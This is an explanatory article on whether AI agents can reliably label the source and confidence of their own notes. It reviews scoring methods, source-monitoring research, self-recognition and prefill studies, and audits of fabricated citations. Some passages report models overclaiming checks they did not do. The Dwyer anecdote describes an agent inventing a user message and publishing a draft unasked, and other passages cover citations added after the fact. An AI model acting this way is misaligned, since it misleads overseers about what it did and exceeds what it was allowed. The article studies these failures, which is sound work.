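# Can language models reliably label the source and confidence of their own notes?

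## What the labels on an agent's note claim, and how to score them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a web search or a command line, and chooses each step based on what the last call returned. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents now work for hours or weeks, and their history soon outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once. To continue, they write notes to themselves and later act on them.

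A note can carry a source label, which records how the agent obtained the content, and a confidence label, which rates how likely the content is to be true. Both would help whoever reads the note next. But the same model writes the note and the labels, and language models confabulate, meaning they produce fluent false statements without evidence and present them as fact. A model that can invent a citation might also write "I checked this" when it didn't. Whether and how often models do this is an empirical question.

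### Why agents depend on notes

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and decides what text it sees. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. If the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and puts the contents into the model's input. Since every call passes through the harness, the harness can keep a tool log, which records each call's inputs, output and time. The log is useful for checking the model's notes because the model doesn't write it.

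Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one inference call (a single run of the model), input and output together. The prompt grows as the agent works, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back to the user. The demonstration agent in *Context engineering* (He, 2026) reads eight review documents on organisms used in ageing research, at about 41,000 tokens each, or some 329,000 in all. It passes 200,000 tokens during the second batch of four. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall what is in the window as it fills, so engineers have a reason to trim even a history that would fit.

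Tool-result clearing trims an agent's context window by replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder, while keeping the record that each call took place. Compaction replaces the whole history with a shorter summary, which the model itself often writes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also save text outside the window and load it later. A note is any text an agent writes for its own later use, including saved memory entries and compaction summaries.

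Anthropic's example of saved notes is an agent playing Pokémon. Over thousands of game steps, it kept running tallies, such as how many steps it had spent training in one area and how many levels its Pikachu had gained. After each context reset, it read the tallies and continued from there. It could no longer recount the steps from its own history, so if a tally had been wrong, it would have continued from the wrong number.

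Clearing creates a milder form of the same dependence. The model can still see that it opened a file, but its notes are the only record it has left of the contents. He points out that an agent that needs the data can call the tool again, which works for an unchanged file but not for an error count at two o'clock yesterday. Anthropic asks why an agent would need to see an old raw result again, and one answer is that somebody may want to compare a note with it.

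Note-taking tools may also lack a separate field for labels. The tool that He's demonstration agent uses to record a finding accepts a single field of free text, so a note shows where the finding came from, or how far to trust it, only if the model includes that in the text.

### One note, three claims

Suppose a maintenance agent has been repairing a failing web service. Shortly before the harness compacts its history, the agent leaves itself a note with three claims: "the restart succeeded at 14:02", "errors fell because of the restart" and "the config file still holds the old key". All three sound equally confident, but the tool log shows that they have different origins.

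| Claim | What the tool log holds | Correct source label |
|---|---|---|
| The restart succeeded at 14:02 | A restart command at 14:02 that returned "success" | Observed |
| Errors fell because of the restart | Two error counts, the later one lower; nothing about the cause | Inferred |
| The config file still holds the old key | No call that opened the file | Assumed |

An observation is a claim whose content appears in the output of a tool that reads the outside world, as the restart does. An inference is a claim that the model derived from other claims and that no tool output states. The sentence about errors contains both. The agent observed that errors fell, but it inferred that the restart was the cause, and a drop in traffic at the same moment could also explain the change. A label on the whole sentence has to match its least supported part, so "inferred" is right, and a careful agent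 would split the sentence in two.

The agent has no evidence for its claim about the config file. Perhaps it took the claim for granted because nobody had mentioned a change. That makes the claim an assumption, which, unlike an inference, has no premises that anyone could inspect. If an operator had told the agent that the key was unchanged, the right label would have been "reported", which covers anything the agent was told. If the file actually holds a new key, the note's unqualified statement is a confabulation.

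### Where the two labels come apart

A source label is a claim about what the agent did before it wrote the note. The tool log shows whether the agent had opened the config file, regardless of what the file contains. If the agent labels its third claim "observed" without having opened the file, the label is wrong even if the old key is still there, because the agent was guessing. The label is also an overclaim, meaning that it reports work the tool log shows the agent did not do.

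A correct label can also be attached to a false claim. Suppose a monitoring tool with a broken sensor returns an error count of zero while the service is failing, and the agent writes "the error count is zero" and labels it "observed". The label is correct because the agent did get that count from the tool, but the count is wrong. Anthropic draws a related distinction, for tests of agents, between what an agent says and the outcome. An agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A log showing that the booking call returned success doesn't necessarily establish that the reservation exists.

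So a claim labeled "inferred" can deserve more confidence than one labeled "observed". For example, if two reliable readings are 40 and 25, the inference that the count fell by 15 deserves more confidence than a reading from a sensor that fails one time in five.

A confidence label is a claim about frequency. If a model labels a note "70%" and the note proves false, that doesn't show the label was wrong, because three in ten such notes should be false. Only a fairly large set of outcomes can show that the model is miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model labels 100 independent notes "90%", usually between 84 and 96 of them will be true. Collecting these outcomes also takes work, because someone has to check each note, for example by opening the config file it describes.

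The log has limits as a check on source labels too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts the links in an agent's record by how each was made. The harness emits some links directly, and anyone can reproduce those from the log. People or other models add others afterwards, by judgement. The agent declares the rest about itself, and the survey ranks these weakest because a model-generated citation may not support the sentence beside it. A source label that the model writes on its own note belongs to this last group.

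Wang and colleagues also separate evidence that supports a claim from events that merely influenced it. A false memory entry, for example, can cause an action without supporting any claim. In the running example, the log is enough to refute the "observed" label on the third claim, because it contains no call that opened the file. Distinguishing a sound inference from an assumption presented as one also requires a support check, a test of whether a given piece of evidence establishes a given claim. Someone has to run that check, because the log doesn't contain its result.

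### Scoring source labels

The natural starting point is a table with the true label of each note down the side and the label that the model assigned along the top. With four labels it has sixteen cells, and the correct ones lie on the diagonal. Most of the danger sits in one off-diagonal cell, the one for inferences that the model labelled "observed". A later reader who sees "observed" has a good reason to skip the check, and in this cell there is nothing to justify skipping it. The share of inferences labelled as observations is therefore worth reporting by itself. (Assumptions labelled "observed" are worse still, and the same arithmetic applies to them.)

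How often an "observed" label is wrong also depends on the mix of observations and inferences among the notes, so a reader can't work it out from that share alone. In this invented example, a model labels 95% of its observations and 40% of its inferences "observed". Here is what happens to 200 notes under two different mixes.

| Mix of notes | True source | Labelled "observed" | Labelled "inferred" |
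|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly readings | 160 observations | 152 | 8 |
| Mostly readings | 40 inferences | 16 | 24 |
| Even | 100 observations | 95 | 5 |
| Even | 100 inferences | 40 | 60 |

When most notes are readings, 168 notes carry the label "observed" and 16 of them are wrong, or 9.5%. With an even mix the label appears on 135 notes and 40 are wrong, which is about 30%. The model has behaved identically in both cases. If p is the share of observations among all notes, the share of wrong "observed" labels is

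0.40 × (1 − p) ÷ [0.95 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p)].

For an agent that mostly reasons and seldom observes (p = 0.2), the formula implies that 63% of the notes it labels "observed" would be its own conclusions.

A single accuracy figure hides all this. In the mix with 160 observations, the model gets 176 of 200 labels right, or 88%, but labelling every note "observed" would get 80%. A test on notes that are mostly tool readings will overstate the accuracy of any model that leans towards "observed", and its results will not carry over to an agent whose notes are mostly conclusions. To keep wrong labels down to 5% of all "observed" labels in the even mix, the model would have to cut the share of conclusions it labels "observed" from 40% to 5%.

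### Scoring confidence labels

A made-up example with ten notes can illustrate the three usual measures. The model gives five notes a confidence of 90%, and four of them are true. It gives the other five a confidence of 60%, and two of them are true.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the notes are right. Calibration error is the average gap between the two when notes are grouped by stated confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Of the notes labeled 90% confident, 80% were right, a gap of 0.10. Of those labeled 60% confident, 40% were right, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the notes, so the calibration error is 0.15. The model was overconfident in both groups.

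The Brier score is the average squared difference between each note's stated confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if the note is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A note labeled 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so a confident mistake raises the score a lot. A note labeled 60% adds 0.16 if true and 0.36 if false. The ten notes add up to 2.25, for a Brier score of 0.225. Labeling every note "50%" would score 0.25.

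Discrimination is how well confidence separates true notes from false ones, whatever its average level. The score is the share of all true-false pairs in which the true note has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. In an example with six true notes and four false ones, the true note has the higher confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs and ties in 10, so the score is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

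These measures can disagree sharply. If a model writes "60%" on all ten notes and six are true, its calibration error is zero. But its discrimination is 0.5, so its labels don't help an agent that has time to recheck only three notes. The Brier score reflects both properties, and on these figures the overconfident model scores slightly better, at 0.225 against 0.24. Discrimination matters most when deciding which notes to recheck, and calibration matters most when deciding whether a 90% note is safe enough to act on without a check.

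### How people judge where a memory came from

People also have to judge whether they perceived a remembered item, heard it from someone or produced it themselves, which psychologists call source monitoring. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework that later work builds on. They argued that people base these judgements on qualities of the remembered experience, use flexible criteria and can make mistakes. In their encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell wrote that a memory typically has no label specifying what it is, so people work out its source from its features. Memories of real events tend to have more detail of sight, place and time, and memories of imagined events tend to have more trace of the mental effort of imagining them. The two kinds of memory overlap in these features, so people can mistake a vivid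 dream for a real event.

Most of these attributions are quick, but some are slower and more deliberate and draw on other knowledge. For example, someone may clearly remember Frank talking at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. Johnson and Mitchell expect people to reason this way mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The most dangerous cell of the label table matches a classic memory error, in which people remember their own inference as something they were told. In experiments in the 1970s, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, mention a more harmful confusion, in which someone only thinks about taking their heart medicine but later remembers taking it. An agent that plans a tool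 call and later notes it as done would be making much the same mistake.

According to the framework, correct and mistaken attributions typically come from the same mechanisms, so an error may not feel like one. Mitchell and MacPherson report some brain-imaging results that fit this account and others that show a difference between correct and mistaken attributions. In one study, correct source memories came with more activity in the hippocampus than source errors did. They also describe patients with damage to both parietal lobes who judged sources as accurately as healthy people but with less confidence, so in people too, confidence about a source can be lower without accuracy being lower.

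A language model is in a similar position only some of the time. While a tool's output is still in the context window, markers separate it from what the model wrote, so the model could in principle look up the source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own test, in which the model could still see the word it had just generated when asked about its source, and so could answer without inference. After compaction, or in a new session, the markers are gone and the model has only the wording of its note. A precise time such as 14:02 may then look as if it came from a real reading even if it didn't. For a fact the model learned in training, there was never a tool call to look up. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) have already built a memory store based on the parallel with people, described in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via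 Typed Memory Representation*. But the parallel doesn't show that models make mistakes in the same places as people, or as often. Testing that requires experiments in which somebody knows the true source of every item.

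## Whether models can tell what they were given from what they produced

To label a note "observed" or "inferred", a model has to distinguish content it was given from content it produced. Its accuracy depends on which clues are still available at that point.

### What a model has to go on

Everything in the context window reaches the model as one stream of tokens, including the user's messages, the tool outputs and the model's own earlier replies. The software that assembles the stream opens each message with a special token, followed by a word for the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool". Nobody can forge a special token by typing its characters, because the software turns typed text into ordinary tokens. A simple and reliable way to find out who sent a passage is therefore to go back to the nearest special token and read the role after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point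 out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer version of the network behind today's language models could do this.

In practice models also guess the source of a text from its content. Short instructions usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools, so a model that goes by style is nearly always right in training and has little reason to learn the stricter rule of going by role markers. Edelman and colleagues found that models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 can mistake text in a tool's output for a message from the user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports measurements of a model's internal representation of who is speaking, taken at every token of an ordinary chat about growing tomatoes. When the style of a passage conflicted with its role marker, the representation matched the style.

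Even a model that read every marker correctly would learn only how a piece of text reached it. If the maintenance agent saves its guess about the config file to disk and opens its notes the next day, the guess comes back as file reader output, correctly marked "tool". Without the original exchange, the model can judge the claim only by how plausible it sounds.

Users have noticed mistakes of this kind. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed them, generated a message saying that they were intentional and that it should deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked why, it replied, "no that was your message!" In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blamed the harness for putting the wrong marker on the model's text. If so, the model would have read the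 marker correctly and still been wrong about who wrote the text. Other users had reported similar behaviour from other products, apparently more often as a conversation neared the limit of the context window. These anecdotes don't establish which component was at fault.

### A test with word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, by Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, reports the most direct experiment so far, which adapts a task from research on human memory. In half of the trials, the model receives a pair of words and has to repeat the second. In the other half, the second word is blank and the model makes one up. The model then labels the second word "external" or "internal" and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six models tested have openly downloadable weights: Gemma 3 with 12 and with 27 billion parameters, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision,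 Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and the larger Llama 4.

In the immediate test, the question about the source came either in the same exchange as the word or two turns later. With the word still in view, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. But most of the models leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would also score 100% on its own words. Results on supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of them right when it answered everything in one reply and 100% when the questions came in separate turns. The smaller Gemma 3 got only 47.9% right with separate turns.

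Some of these errors began when a model failed to copy the word it had just been given, before it judged the source. In the one-reply version, the smaller Gemma 3 copied only 53 of 144 supplied words correctly, but it named the right source for all 53. With separate turns, it copied 129 correctly but named the right source for only 53.5% of those.

The delayed test is closer to what an agent with notes faces. The models first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs. Then they saw the first word of each pair and had to say whether they had been given the second word or had made it up. In half the runs, they received feedback after every answer.

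| Delayed test | Supplied words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% |
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 61.5% of their own words to an outside source. This is the dangerous direction, because an agent that made the same mistake with its notes would label its own conclusions "observed". Since the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of word, about 45% of all the "external" answers were about words that the model had made up. (People lean the same way on similar word pairs.)

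The averages also overstate most of the models' ability. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer, and a score of zero means no ability. Without feedback, most of the models scored about zero. They did better on supplied words because they answered "external" most of the time. The lower-precision variant of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was the extreme case, attributing all of its own words to an outside source in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 could do the task, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter runs, where a flawless run would score about 2.8, and 1.6 in the longer ones.

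The delay may not have removed the pairs from the models' context, although the authors interpret the result as what happens when a model can no longer look up the answer. The pairs and the questions belonged to one growing conversation, and the authors left the context window at the software's default length. In the shorter runs, with only a few words per turn, the pairs were probably still in the window. If so, most of the models failed to find an answer that was in their context, and Llama 3.3 may have succeeded only because it could look the answer up. Compaction would remove that option, so the study may well understate the problem for an agent that has lost its original history.

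### Confidence and feedback

A model that misjudged sources would still be useful if its confidence was lower when it was wrong, because someone could check the low-confidence labels. The immediate test showed some sign of this, as confidence was higher when the judgement was right and lower when the model had failed to copy the word.

In the delayed test, being right no longer predicted confidence. Within a run, the average gap between confidence in right and wrong judgements was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was slightly higher for right answers when there was no feedback and slightly higher for wrong answers when there was, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. In the runs where the relationship could be calculated, confidence followed correctness better for supplied words than for the model's own. The best predictor of confidence, by far, was which model was answering.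 The most confident of the six models was the Gemma variant that had attributed its own words to an outside source in nearly every run.

Feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words from 38.5% to 56.7%, but accuracy on supplied words fell by about as much, so the average of the two hardly changed. The models had mainly stopped favouring "external". The odds of their miscopying a supplied word also rose almost fourfold.

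Two models reacted to feedback in stranger ways. The smaller Gemma 3 reached a d′ of −0.95 in the shorter runs, so it was more likely to say "internal" about a supplied word than about one of its own. It could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but it reversed the labels. Llama 3.3 became a little better at judging sources, with a d′ of 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. Its confidence scored 0.34 on the discrimination measure from the previous section, where 0.5 is chance, so its wrong judgements tended to carry the higher ratings. According to the paper, this happened because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word, and within the supplied words its confidence became more informative. A user who sees only a label and one confidence number can't correct for that difference.

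It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an agent's notes. A single word offers few clues to its origin, but a claim in a note may contain a file name or an error message that could help or mislead the model. The instructions were terse and came in a data format, so some of the poor scores may be due to models misunderstanding the question. All six models are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. The authors add that they tested only one decoding setting and one kind of feedback, and that their results are purely behavioural and don't explain the mechanism.

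### Recognising its own writing

Nobody appears to have repeated the delayed test on a frontier model, but related experiments include newer models. The oldest line of work tests whether a model can recognise text it wrote earlier. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several positive results. In one, Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of a small Llama 3 model recognised its own text across several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

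Other tests have found that models are poor at recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) describes a test in which models read texts by ten different models and judged whether each text was their own. If each model wrote a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would score 90%, and most of the models scored lower than that. They rarely said "yes", and when they had to name the writer, they did about as well as chance. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they thought best.

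A model may contain information about whether it wrote a text even when its answer doesn't reflect it. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations can tell the model's summaries of news articles from summaries by people. However, this is easier than telling apart the summaries of two similar models, and an agent can't use such a classifier unless somebody builds it into the harness.

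Even perfect recognition of its own writing would not help an agent label the sources of its notes, because it writes all of them itself. "The restart succeeded at 14:02" and "the config file still holds the old key" are both in the model's own words, although the content of only one came from a tool. Recognition would help mainly where an agent has to separate its own notes from text that a user or another agent saved in the same place.

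### Words put in a model's mouth

Researchers can also prefill a model's reply, which means writing part of it and letting the model continue from there. The prefilled words carry the marker for the model's own turn, so a model that disowns them must be relying on something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) reports prefilling an out-of-place word, which Claude models tended to disown when asked about it. They were more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had inserted the corresponding concept into their internal activations at a point before the word appeared. The visible text was the same in both cases, which suggests that the models were comparing the word with a trace of what they had been about to write. Lindsey calls such abilities quite unreliable in most of the experiments. They were strongest in Claude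 Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

Later tests show how much the result depends on style. In one, whose instructions appear in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.1 that its opening had a 50% chance of being prefilled and asked it to look for abrupt changes of style. A model could pass such a test by reading carefully, with no trace of its earlier processing.

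In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out some of the easy clues. They collected 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. When the text argued against the model's usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted. The model never disowned its own text. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning, so it can detect inserted text but often fails to when asked a plain question.

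In longer transcripts of agents at work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. An agent that judged its notes this way might label a finding as its own only if it worked out. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly every coding session, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its coding sessions and close to chance on chats, while the reverse was true of GPT-5.2. Some of the models' apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in the text, and the results changed when the researchers removed them.

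Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same conversations for 14 models and replacing some of the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling original replies from replaced ones, with a discrimination score of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced replies. This second result matters more for an agent's notes, because an agent that resumes work from its notes is also continuing, and normally nobody asks it whether it wrote each line.

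### Read in a document or known from training

A model can also confuse what it has just read with what it learned in training. An agent that opens the documentation of a popular software library already knows much of it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when the document and the model's trained-in knowledge agree, they lead to the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for test questions where only one of the two sources is available. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examined existing tools for tracing an answer back to its context and found that all of them performed near chance at separating the two sources when they overlap.

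If the documentation states a claim, "observed" is the right label even if the model already knew it from training, so this overlap does little harm by itself. Labeling goes wrong when the model adds a detail from training that the document doesn't contain, such as a default setting from an older version of the library, and marks the whole claim "observed".

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does when it reports where an answer came from. They gave four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After the model answered, they asked whether the answer came from the "context" or from its "knowledge". The model answered "Tokyo" and reported "context" when the document said that the capital was Tokyo, but answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge" when the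 document was about snow on the hills.

Afendulev and colleagues then altered the models' key-value cache after the models had answered but before asking them about the answer's source. The cache is a set of numbers that a model stores for each token and uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the same question produces different numbers if the model has read a different document first. The researchers first removed the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with another document's, and left the rest alone. None of the four models changed any of its reports about the source, even though they could quote the new document when asked, so they weren't checking the answer against the document currently in the cache.

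Next, the researchers left the document unchanged but replaced the cached numbers for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then matched the run that the numbers came from. For example, a model whose document said "The capital of France is Paris" reported that it had answered from its own knowledge. On the two smaller models, the researchers also found that they could reverse almost any report by shifting these numbers in a particular direction. The same shift, applied while the model was still answering, changed which source it used in 51% to 85% of cases, even against explicit instructions.

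So these models have a trace of how they produced the answer, which is a better guide to its source than plausibility. The trace may still not be enough for a label, because Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether it records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was there. They also kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report came out as expected. In most conditions at least 92% of runs met that test, which suggests that the reports are usually right when the facts are this simple. But when the document said "Paris", the expected report was "context", so a model that ignored the document and recalled the answer would also have passed if it reported "context". The conversations were all under 300 tokens long, so it's unknown whether the trace lasts through hours of work.

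The trace probably doesn't survive when a harness edits an agent's history. The researchers removed the document but kept the numbers the model had computed while the document was still there. When a harness clears an old tool output or compacts the history, the model generally has to recompute those numbers from the remaining text alone. An agent that labels a claim right after reading a tool output can therefore use both the output and the trace, but it loses both once the harness clears the output.

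## Fabricated citations, and whether invented facts come with invented sources

A citation, like the label "observed" on a note, states where a claim came from, but outsiders can check a citation by looking up the source. Researchers have checked several hundred thousand citations written by language models, so there is far more evidence about citations than about the labels on agents' notes.

### Four ways a citation can fail

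Suppose the maintenance agent writes that a software library "retries a failed connection three times by default" and cites a page of the library's documentation. That page may not exist, or it may have a different title or cover a different version from the one cited. It may match the citation but not mention retries. Or it may state the default, but the agent may have recalled the number from training and searched for a page only after writing the sentence.

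A reader can catch an invented source or wrong details by looking up the cited page, and can check whether the page supports the claim by reading it. But the finished text doesn't show whether the agent used the page or found it afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In its example, a model names the capital of Germany from memory and cites a document that happens to agree, so the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper conjectures that judging faithfulness requires a record of how the system produced the citation, as well as the citation itself.

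This is the mildest of the four failures in a note, because "observed" is still the right label once a tool output states the claim. But an agent looking for confirmation may accept a near match. In a second version of the Germany example, the cited document only contains the city's name.

### How often models invent references

In an early count of fabricated citations, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) uses this count as a baseline.

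Naser's audit covers references from ten commercial models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI research. Naser searched three scholarly databases for each of 69,557 citations and scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Citations scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated, or invented. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

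Most of these citations were distorted rather than invented. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79. GPT-4.1-mini checked 75 citations in that band with a web search and judged 71 real. If all the citations in that band count as real, the range narrows to 9% to 24%. Only 6% of the failures resembled no indexed publication.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a citation as invented if they found no closely matching title. Half of the 331,809 citations were invented by this measure. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest, at 95%. In Naser's audit, which used a stricter threshold for a match, the same DeepSeek model's rate was 29%, so differences between audits probably come partly from what each counts as a match. The models in *GhostCite* invented 28% of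 the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025.

Newer models invent references less often, but their references still need checking. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses, and in 35.3% of those from the five models first released in 2026. The task may be harder than an ordinary request, because in 50 of the passages the removed reference was itself invented, so there may have been no real paper that fitted well.

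Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. In Topaz and colleagues' data, such references had the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right authors only 52% of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers equally often, in about 77% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 79% of those references and Sonnet in 29%. Identifying a source and describing it are evidently separate abilities. An agent could likewise attribute a note to the right tool call and still give the wrong time or file name.

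People miss some invented references too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in the journal archive PubMed Central. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons such as bad formatting, so the researchers measured the rise above the rate from before language models were widely used. They estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued through December. By that August, the rate ranged from 0.2% of references in the biology preprints to 1.9% in the social science ones. These rates are far below those of the models, presumably because people still find most references themselves and check some of the others. But when biology preprints with invented references were later published in journals, 85% of those references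 remained.

### What search tools fix

Researchers ran most of these audits with web search turned off, but an agent can usually look things up. How much searching helps depends on the kind of failure.

Invented sources seem to become much rarer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave in their answers. They classed between 3% and 13% of addresses as invented, meaning that the address didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed. Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for simpler search systems. Nearly all of that gap came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%,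 while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

The lower rates may not all be due to search, because web addresses and journal references differ. Xu and colleagues tested the effect directly by running their 13 models with and without online search and step-by-step reasoning. The average rate of invention was slightly higher with both turned on (55% against 53%). However, they accessed the models through an intermediary service, and its search setting may not match the developers' own tools.

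An explicit check works better than relying on the model to search. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that reports whether an address works and let them revise their answers. The share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%, although the tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links. In a preliminary run, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

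Wrong details in citations of real papers are harder to eliminate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic entry, with search turned on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which the researchers attribute to models relying on memory even when they can search. Search engines may also cover recent papers less well. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt a record while processing the search results.

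Rao and Callison-Burch then had a program fetch the publisher's record and asked the model to revise its entry against it. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%, which left more than a fifth with an error. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had used the same program to help build their answer key.

A model that uses search can still cite sources that don't support its claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models. Their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider, and it fell as the systems searched more. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic could easily take that as confirmation of the claim.

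In some deep-research agents, one model reads web pages and writes short research notes, and another writes the report from those notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare each sentence of the report with the notes behind it and with a list of the web addresses that the agent verified. This can show where the second model misread a note. But a sentence can match its note and still be false if the note misstates the page's content, so someone has to check the note against the page too.

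A model needs a document to add a late citation, so search gives it more opportunity to do so. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia. They also found that three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers added late citations about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often. This isn't surprising, because the reward depended only on the answer.

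### Why it matters whether the errors coincide

The audits of invented references count them but don't record whether the claims they accompany are true. An invented reference does less damage next to a true sentence than next to a false one, and the same goes for notes.

In this made-up example, an agent has written 20 inferences. Ten are false, and the agent has mislabelled ten of the 20 as "observed". The number of false notes labelled "observed" depends on how much the two errors overlap.

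| Relation between the errors | False, labelled "observed" | False, labelled "inferred" | True, labelled "observed" | True, labelled "inferred" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never together | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Testing only the facts would show a 50% error rate in every row, and so would testing only the labels. But if the agent later rechecks only the notes labelled "inferred", it catches five of the ten false notes when errors in facts and labels are unrelated. It catches none when the errors always occur together, because every note it rechecks is true.

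More generally, take N inferences, of which a share f are false and a share m are mislabelled. The expected number of false notes labelled "observed" is

N × [f × m + φ × √(f(1 − f) × m(1 − m))],

where φ is the correlation between the two errors. In the example this comes to 5 + 5φ. The correlation makes a larger relative difference when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 inferences are false and 10 are mislabelled, one false note passes as an observation when the errors are unrelated, but ten do when they coincide. An evaluation that reports two low error rates could therefore be out by a factor of ten on the number that matters most. To avoid this, it has to record both results for each note.

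### The case for a shared cause

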